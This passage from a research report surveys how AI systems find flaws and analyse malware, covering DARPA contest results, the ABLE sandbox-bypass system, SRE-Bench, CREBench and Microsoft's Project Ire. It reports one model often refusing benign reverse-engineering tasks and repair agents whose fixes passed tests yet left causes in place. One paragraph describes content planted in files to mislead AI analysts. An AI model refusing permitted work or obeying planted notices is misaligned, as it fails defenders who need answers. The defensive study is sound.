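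The models helped in two situations. Fifteen of the 22 flaws were in tasks that told the system which code had recently changed, so a model could read a short passage and work out what would trigger the flaw. In other cases, the flawed code ran only on inputs that random changes almost never produce, such as text matching a pattern, a compressed file or data in an unusual encoding. A model could read the code that checked the input and write a small program to produce a suitable one. In 2016, teams used symbolic execution for this. By 2025, only Team Atlanta still combined fuzzing with symbolic reasoning, while six of the seven teams used language models to suggest inputs.

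This result is encouraging for detecting plain trigger checks, which also guard rarely executed code. But the models had readable source code, often with a hint about where to look. Malware usually arrives compiled, and its author may have disguised it.

The models did worse when the condition involved several steps of cryptography. Every system missed two flaws in the data-transfer program curl that could be triggered only through such calculations, one of which used the AES cipher. The organizers had planted these flaws to be findable, so the information needed to find them was available. Zhang and colleagues blame errors that the models accumulated over the steps, and suggest giving them tools to check each one.

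Some of the planted flaws were backdoors, which are closer to malware than ordinary mistakes are. Several carried a revealing label, and simple repair programs could delete them. A disguised backdoor in a Java program crashed the software but left few clues to the cause, and no team repaired it. These cases are too few to show how well the systems would find backdoors whose authors wanted to hide them.

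The systems also had to judge 13 warnings from other analysis tools, eight of which were genuine. The two teams that relied on a language model's judgment for all 13 judged ten and nine correctly, while calling every warning genuine would have been correct for eight. Teams that accepted a warning only when they had an input that proved it made fewer mistakes, but they could never show that a warning was false, just as a sandbox run in which a file does nothing suspicious cannot show that the file is harmless.

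Repairs also had to be treated with caution. Zhang and colleagues had the general-purpose programming agent Claude Code and a simpler agent repair the planted flaws. Among repairs that passed every automatic test, experts found that 38% of Claude Code's and 46% of the simpler agent's were wrong, often because they stopped the crash without removing its cause. For the more accurate contest systems, 16% to 21% were wrong.

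### What became of the systems

The rules required all finalists to publish their systems as open source, and four did so on the day of the result. DARPA then offered $1.4 million in further prizes for using them on important software. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the teams had found 83 vulnerabilities by the time this work ended in March 2026.

Wider use has been harder because the systems were built for large rented clusters and budgets of hundreds of dollars per task, while many open-source projects depend on a few volunteers. *OSS-CRS* (2026) presents a framework for running the released systems on ordinary open-source projects, which Zhang and colleagues see as a start on the problem. They also note that general-purpose models became much better at finding and repairing flaws in early 2026, and they expect this to make future systems simpler.

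### The part of the program that a keyed payload withholds

In both contests, the systems had the whole program. They could run it any number of times on any input and read every instruction it might execute. A defender who has a copy of malware with a plain trigger check is in a similar position, although the malware may be larger and better disguised than anything in the 2016 contest.

With a keyed payload, the defender can read only the code that collects features of the computer, derives a key and tries to decrypt the rest. Fuzzing and symbolic execution fail at the decryption for the same reasons as related sandbox methods, and a language model can explain the readable code but not the encrypted payload. The contest systems' speed would only help defenders test more guesses about the target.

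## Tests of language models as malware analysts

The systems in DARPA's second contest could read source code, but a malware analyst usually has only the compiled program, which the malware's author may have disguised. Tests published in 2026 measured how well language models handle such programs, either by helping a sandbox get past a check that stopped the malware or by working as analysts with reverse-engineering tools. The best results improved so quickly that a score from the spring is a poor guide to how well a model from the autumn performs.

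### Helping a sandbox past a check

*A Large Language Model Approach to Generating Bypass Rules for Malware Evasion* describes ABLE, a system for analyzing malware that quits early in a sandbox. A skilled analyst would look for the check that made the program quit and force the opposite result. ABLE has a language model propose where to do this, then tests the proposal by running the malware.

The sandbox first runs the sample at least four times without intervening, and ABLE keeps the most eventful run as a baseline. A language model then reads the recorded instructions that led up to the sample's exit and writes rules telling the sandbox where to intervene. Conventional software corrects common formatting errors and sends back any rules it cannot repair. The sandbox then runs the sample again with these rules. If the malware crashes, does nothing new or never reaches the chosen point, ABLE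 reports this to the model, which revises its rules. The loop stops after three rounds.

The researchers tested ABLE on 334 Windows samples from 2020 to 2024 that other tools had marked as evasive. They counted a sample as a success if a rule took effect, the program did not crash, and the sandbox detected at least one behavior missing from the baseline. ABLE succeeded on 264 samples, or 79%.

The 79% pools the results of 16 combinations, since the researchers tried four small models with four styles of instruction each. The best single combination succeeded on 92 samples, or 27.5%. The models had quite different strengths, since 102 samples were solved by only one of the four models and just 25 by all of them. The first round succeeded on 186 samples, and revision in later rounds added 78, which is 29.5% of all successes.

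The sandbox ran 13,778 times, or about 41 times per sample. This took about 765 hours on one computer, or roughly ten samples a day. That is too slow for any company to check every e-mail attachment, but the researchers estimate that an analyst working by hand would need days or weeks per sample. The models were small enough to run on a single graphics card. A large current model might need far fewer attempts, but the researchers did not test one.

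Getting a program to show one new behavior is much easier than getting it to run its harmful part. The most common new behavior, which appeared in 109 samples, was a query about the keyboard layout, which harmless programs also make. Some of the new behavior may be ordinary variation between runs, because a program that runs dozens of times will occasionally do something it did not do in the baseline. Requiring that a rule take effect reduces this risk but does not remove it. Other discoveries were useful. In one sample of SystemBC, which attackers use to control infected computers, ABLE exposed the addresses of the control servers, which the same sandbox had missed without help.

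The researchers also report that ABLE identified 47% more malware families than the best existing service. The figure compares ABLE's 712 matches between samples and families with 484 by a commercial sandbox. Since there were only 334 samples, many must have matched several families. A more telling result is that for 24 samples (7%), ABLE found a family that no other service had reported. The other services' results came from existing reports, which probably rest on far fewer runs.

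There is no record of everything these samples would do if fully activated, so the researchers could measure only the improvement over the baseline. They also note that the tools they used to select evasive samples may miss unfamiliar techniques. Most of the model's rules used one simple kind of intervention, which may explain why they did not work on 21% of the samples.

ABLE's test concerned sandbox evasion, but the loop does not depend on what the malware checks for. The researchers' main example is a password stealer that quits once its license has expired, a condition unrelated to sandboxes. The loop should also work on a plain trigger check that ends the program when the target is absent, though the test did not deliberately include one. With a keyed payload, the model would receive the same feedback as after a badly placed intervention and would keep trying other places.

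### Large programs that no model has seen

A sandbox can work around one decision in a program without anyone understanding the program. Understanding it is harder, and Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues (2026) built the benchmark SRE-Bench to measure this in *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity*. Experts spent more than 5,000 hours writing 19 programs, which average about 16,900 lines of code and remain private. The researchers compiled them in different ways, with and without protection against analysis, to get 262 versions. Each version has six tasks that software can grade.

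The programs are private because a model may recognize public ones from its training data. The researchers demonstrated this with three file compressors. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 both solved all eight versions of a public compressor with only about 200 new lines, typically for $2 to $3 and in about ten minutes. They also solved all eight versions of a private compressor of only 1,100 lines. On the benchmark's own compressor, which is private and large, GPT-5.6 Sol solved seven versions and GPT-5.5 solved three, at average costs of $31 and $24 respectively. In *Reveree*, Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues (2026) found that models could produce answers for one popular collection of public exercises from the description alone, without seeing the program.

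Spence and colleagues first tested eight models in the form available to customers, with the providers' safeguards against hacking switched on. Each model had the same tools and a limit of 500 steps and six hours per version.

| Model | Versions graded | Fully solved, share of graded | Fully solved, share of all 262 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 181 | 82.3% | 56.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 254 | 31.5% | 30.5% |
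| Claude Fable 5.1 | 223 | 26.9% | 22.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 256 | 12.5% | 12.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 262 | 3.8% | 3.8% |
| Grok 4.5 | 218 | 0.9% | 0.8% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 262 | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 262 | 0% | 0% |

A run went ungraded if the model refused the task or reached its text limit. GPT-6 Astra often refused, although none of the tasks involved attacking anything. A refusal is as useless as a wrong answer to a defender with an urgent file, so the last column better reflects what a customer would have got. The refusals were also uneven, and GPT-6 Astra received no grade on any of the 64 versions of the game programs. Those programs contain the hidden behavior most similar to a trigger, so the model's 82.3% score does not measure its skill at analyzing such behavior.

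The cost varied less than the results. GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model, cost $13.50 and took 18 minutes per version on average, while GPT-5.6 Sol cost $42.50 and took an hour and a half. Even at the lower price, analyzing a million files would cost a company $13.5 million, so AI analysts of this kind are affordable only for the few files that earlier stages of a defense could not classify.

A second set of tests, run inside OpenAI and Anthropic, covered five models with no safeguards or spending limit. Each model used its maker's agent software and had four attempts at every version at the highest effort setting. GPT-6 Astra fully solved 88.0% of versions on an average attempt and 99.2% at least once in four attempts. Claude Opus 5.5, a newer model than any Claude in the first set, reached 82.1% and 98.1%. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 55.8% and 68.7%, far above its result under customer conditions.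 At medium effort it solved only 5.8% on an average attempt, so much of its performance depended on how long it could reason.

### Malware cleanup and hidden behavior

Two of SRE-Bench's five kinds of program are especially relevant to dormant malware. One is imitation malware, which simulates six effects, such as encrypting files and contacting a control server, without doing real harm. The agent must write a cleanup tool that permanently removes every effect and leaves the user's own files alone. The effects' names and locations change from run to run, so the agent must understand how the program generates them.

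The other kind is a dungeon game with six hidden behaviors that never occur in normal play. Each one occurs only under particular conditions and gives no visible sign. The agent has to work out the conditions from the compiled code and submit a series of moves that meets them. This is close to what an analyst does with a plain trigger check.

The table gives results from the tests without safeguards, averaged over the benchmark's four programming languages. A version counts as solved only if the agent completed all six tasks.

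| Model | Malware, average attempt | Malware, any of four | Hidden behavior, average attempt | Hidden behavior, any of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 88% | 100% | 68% | 97% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 84% | 100% | 54% | 92% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20% | 48% | 13% | 25% |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | 18% | 47% | 18% | 41% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 8% | 28% | 5% | 16% |

The three weaker models were generally competent at reverse engineering. Mythos 5.1 solved nearly every version of the network and file-format programs but rarely found all six hidden behaviors. A high average score on reverse engineering is therefore poor evidence that a model can find triggers.

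Requiring agents to trigger all six hidden behaviors also obscures partial success. Vals AI's *SRE Bench* (2026), a public leaderboard for the benchmark, ranked GPT-5.6 Sol first on September 1. The model had fully solved none of the game versions but triggered an average of 3.5 of the six behaviors. An analyst who finds three or four triggers in a suspicious program has learned a great deal, and one may be enough to reveal the target. On the other hand, the agents knew something was hidden, while an analyst with an unfamiliar program does not know that and has to decide when to give up.

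Some failures on malware came from misunderstanding the assignment. When the researchers added one sentence explaining how they graded the cleanup, Opus 5.5's overall benchmark score rose from 76.3% to 82.1%, while Mythos 5.1's rose by less than a percentage point.

### Protected programs

Nearly half of the 262 versions have extra protection, which encrypts and disguises the code and interferes with analysis tools. Spence and colleagues compared these versions with unprotected ones compiled in the same way. Under customer conditions, GPT-5.6 Sol's average score fell from 4.69 to 2.50 out of six. Claude Fable 5.1's score fell from 5.33, second only to GPT-6 Astra's on the unprotected versions, to 0.32. GPT-6 Astra's score fell by 0.10, although its cost per point was about one and a half times as high.

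In the tests without safeguards, protection had little effect on the strongest models. GPT-6 Astra solved 89% of unprotected versions on an average attempt, and between 83% and 91% of protected ones, depending on the type of protection. Opus 5.5 solved 85% of unprotected versions and between 70% and 88% of protected ones. The researchers designed more than half of the protection techniques themselves and knew of no public versions of these, so the models probably had not memorized ways around them.

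The high scores on protected programs support optimism about detecting disguised malware that runs, but they are very little evidence about a keyed payload that cannot run on the analyst's computer. The protected programs did run there. A program has to decrypt its instructions to run, and an analyst who controls the computer can then observe them. Spence and colleagues acknowledge that their own protection can make code hard to see on such a machine but cannot keep it hidden for good. Some versions got part of the key from a server, but the server supplied it for each permitted run. A keyed payload on the wrong computer never decrypts, so the analyst cannot observe its instructions by trying to run it.

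### Choosing the right answer

GPT-6 Astra's score of 99.2% counts a version as solved if the benchmark's private grader found any of four attempts to be right. Analysts of real malware have no such grader, so they must choose among several reports from the same model, which may contradict each other.

GPT-6 Astra was right in all four attempts on 191 versions, in some but not all attempts on 69, and in none on two. Picking one attempt at random for each version would give the right answer 88% of the time. Choosing the most common of the four answers would raise this to between 90% and 95%, depending on how often the wrong answers matched. That estimate assumes that someone can tell when two answers are equivalent, which is easy for a decoded file and harder for a cleanup program. Spence and colleagues did not test any method of choosing among the attempts.

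The severity of the problem depends on what the analyst is asking. If an agent claims that a program attacks under a certain condition, a defender can create that condition in a sandbox and watch. The hidden behaviors in the game were silent, so the agents could not confirm their answers as easily. Most real attacks have visible effects that a defender could use to reject false claims about a trigger. A defender cannot confirm in this way that a program has no trigger. If an agent finds nothing in three attempts but finds a working trigger in the fourth, the fourth answer is right, even if a majority vote would reject it.

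### Keys that are in the program

Malware hides some of its data by encrypting it with a key that the program carries. In *CREBench*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how well models recover such keys. They wrote their own versions of 48 standard encryption methods and built 432 small programs from them. Each program encrypts the user's input and accepts it if the result matches a stored value. The agent has to name the encryption method, recover the key, reproduce the program's encryption in new code, and find the input that the program accepts. Each step earns up to 25 points.

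The key can always be recovered from the file. A third of the programs store it whole, a third store it in scattered pieces, and the rest compute it from a fixed starting number. GPT-5.4 did best, averaging 64 points out of 100, while its predecessor GPT-5.2 scored 59. GPT-5.4 found the accepted input for 59% of the programs in at least one of three attempts.

A team of three human experts scored 92 points. The true gap between the experts and the models is probably wider than the difference in average scores, because the experts worked only on 48 programs from the hardest level, while the models' averages include two easier levels. But the experts could also look things up on the internet and had up to two hours for each program, whereas the models had to finish within 30 rounds of tool use.

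When the models could not identify an encryption method, they tended to name a famous one that resembled it, most often AES, without expressing doubt. In failed attempts, they often kept watching the program run in a debugger without making progress, whereas in successful attempts they used the debugger sparingly, to confirm a particular point. On the hardest combination of settings, switching from the researchers' own agent software to Codex, OpenAI's commercial agent, raised the share of programs for which GPT-5.4 found the accepted input from 39.6% to 52.1%.

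Later models would very likely do better. Under SRE-Bench's customer conditions, the share of graded versions that OpenAI's models fully solved rose from 3.8% with GPT-5.5, the model after GPT-5.4, to 82.3% with GPT-6 Astra. Encryption should therefore become less effective at hiding malware that carries its own key. Asghar and colleagues found that most malware authors who use encryption ship the key with the program, so this progress affects a large amount of malware, but not keyed payloads, which don't contain their key.

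### Comparison with people, and where agents fail

Models did better in a more recent comparison with people. In *Humans vs. Machines*, Doria, De Rosa and colleagues (2026) gave nine models two small programs that people had analyzed in an earlier study. Neither the people nor the models could run the programs. Another language model graded the written reports on seven points of understanding, and the researchers checked a sample of its grades by hand. GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 performed about as well as the best human analysts on both programs, in the sense that the researchers could rule out a deficit of more than one point.

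Human analysts followed the structure of the program and kept returning to parts they had already read, while the strongest models jumped from place to place, collected a lot of code and seldom looked at any of it again. The models' approach works as long as everything they have read fits in their context, the text a model can take into account at one time. Doria and colleagues measured 4,000 real programs and found that between 1.9% and 39.1%, depending on the group, would overfill a context of one million tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Those figures are for decompiled code, which resembles source code. Machine instructions took up about twice as much room.

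Program size may matter more for finding a trigger than for most other tasks. A trigger check can be a few instructions in a large, otherwise ordinary program, so an agent that cannot read all the code has to choose well which parts to read. An agent identifying a program's general purpose can skip most of the code without much risk.

Benkraouda and colleagues studied where agents get stuck by giving nine models 88 public exercises and dividing the work into stages, from identifying the file type to producing the answer. On hard exercises, the agents usually mapped out the program's structure but failed to understand what it was doing, including which conditions a valid input had to meet. An analyst looking for a trigger has to get past this stage. More time, persistence or reasoning effort turned few of the failed attempts into successes.

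This seems to conflict with SRE-Bench, where more effort raised GPT-5.6 Sol's result almost tenfold. More effort may help with a large program because a model can understand every part and still need a long time to put the parts together. When a model fails on a small exercise, it may have met something it cannot work out. This explanation is only a guess, since the two studies also used different models.

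### Deciding whether a file is malicious

In all of these tests, somebody had already decided that the program was worth analyzing. None of them measured how often an AI analyst would label a harmless program as malicious. Microsoft measured this for Project Ire, a prototype it presented in August 2025. It uses a language model and reverse-engineering tools to examine a file, collects evidence and decides whether the file is malicious.

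On a public collection of Windows drivers, which are programs that operate hardware, Project Ire detected 83% of the malicious files (its recall), and 98% of the files it flagged were malicious (its precision). Microsoft then tested Project Ire on nearly 4,000 files that the company's automated systems could not classify and had left for human experts. Precision was 89%, but recall fell to 26%. Project Ire wrongly flagged about 4% of the benign files.

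The 89% depends heavily on the mix of files. Together, the three figures for the difficult files imply that more than half of them were malicious. Only about one in 29 of the unclassified programs that Kaya and colleagues studied was malicious. With the same error rates, fewer than one in five malware verdicts on those programs would be correct. Project Ire also predates every model in SRE-Bench's public comparison. A current model might well find more than a quarter of the difficult malware, but the reverse-engineering scores don't measure how many harmless files it would wrongly flag.

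Content in a file can also mislead an AI analyst about what the program does. Crawford, Phillips and McClure (2026) showed this in *Automatically Attacking Software Reverse Engineering AI Agents*, using four very small programs and two open-weight models. Stronger models may be harder to influence. Spence and colleagues put notices in some of their programs with a request that AI systems not analyze them, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 promptly dismissed these as irrelevant. In one case the notice helped an agent find the protected code. A polite request is a weak test, though, and a defender still has reason to check an AI analyst's verdict against what the program does in a sandbox.

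### When the key is missing

Each benchmark task can be solved with the material provided. Every program in SRE-Bench has a reference solution that earns full marks, and every key in CREBench is in the file or can be derived from it. ABLE's successes were samples whose hidden code could run in the sandbox after a forced decision. None of the three studies reports a test with a payload whose key depends on a computer the analyst does not have, so any conclusion they suggest about such payloads is an inference.

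The inference is fairly safe for plain trigger checks, because the strongest models have found such conditions in programs far larger than many pieces of malware. The main doubts are about very large programs and cases where nobody has told the model that there is something to find.

With a keyed payload, an analyst can read only the code that derives the key and attempts the decryption. The benchmarks suggest that a strong model could describe this code well, including the encryption method and the kinds of features that go into the key. It could probably also notice that an ordinary application has little reason to contain such code. That would justify a warning, as long as the model did not also flag harmless software that derives keys from the computer it runs on.

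The results give no evidence that a model could read the encrypted part without the key, and the theoretical limit on keyed payloads applies to every model. Scores on SRE-Bench rose from 31.5% to 82.3% because models got better at understanding code that the analyst could eventually see, so the rise gives no reason to expect similar gains on keyed payloads.

A strong model might still find a flaw in the way an attacker made the key. If the readable code uses only part of the information it collects, or reduces it to a small number of possible keys, a computer could try every key. CREBench offers some support for this, because a third of its programs generate their keys in a predictable way and the models often noticed. But those programs contained the starting number, so the agent only had to repeat the calculation. With a keyed payload, the model would have to notice that there were few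 possible keys and then try them, which CREBench did not test.

Researchers could measure these abilities separately. They could give agents harmless imitations of keyed payloads, mixed with ordinary software that also derives keys from the computer it runs on. They could then record how often the agents warn correctly, identify the features that the key depends on, and decrypt the payload. Giving only some agents a copy of the target computer would show how much any success depended on having the right machine rather than on analyzing the program.
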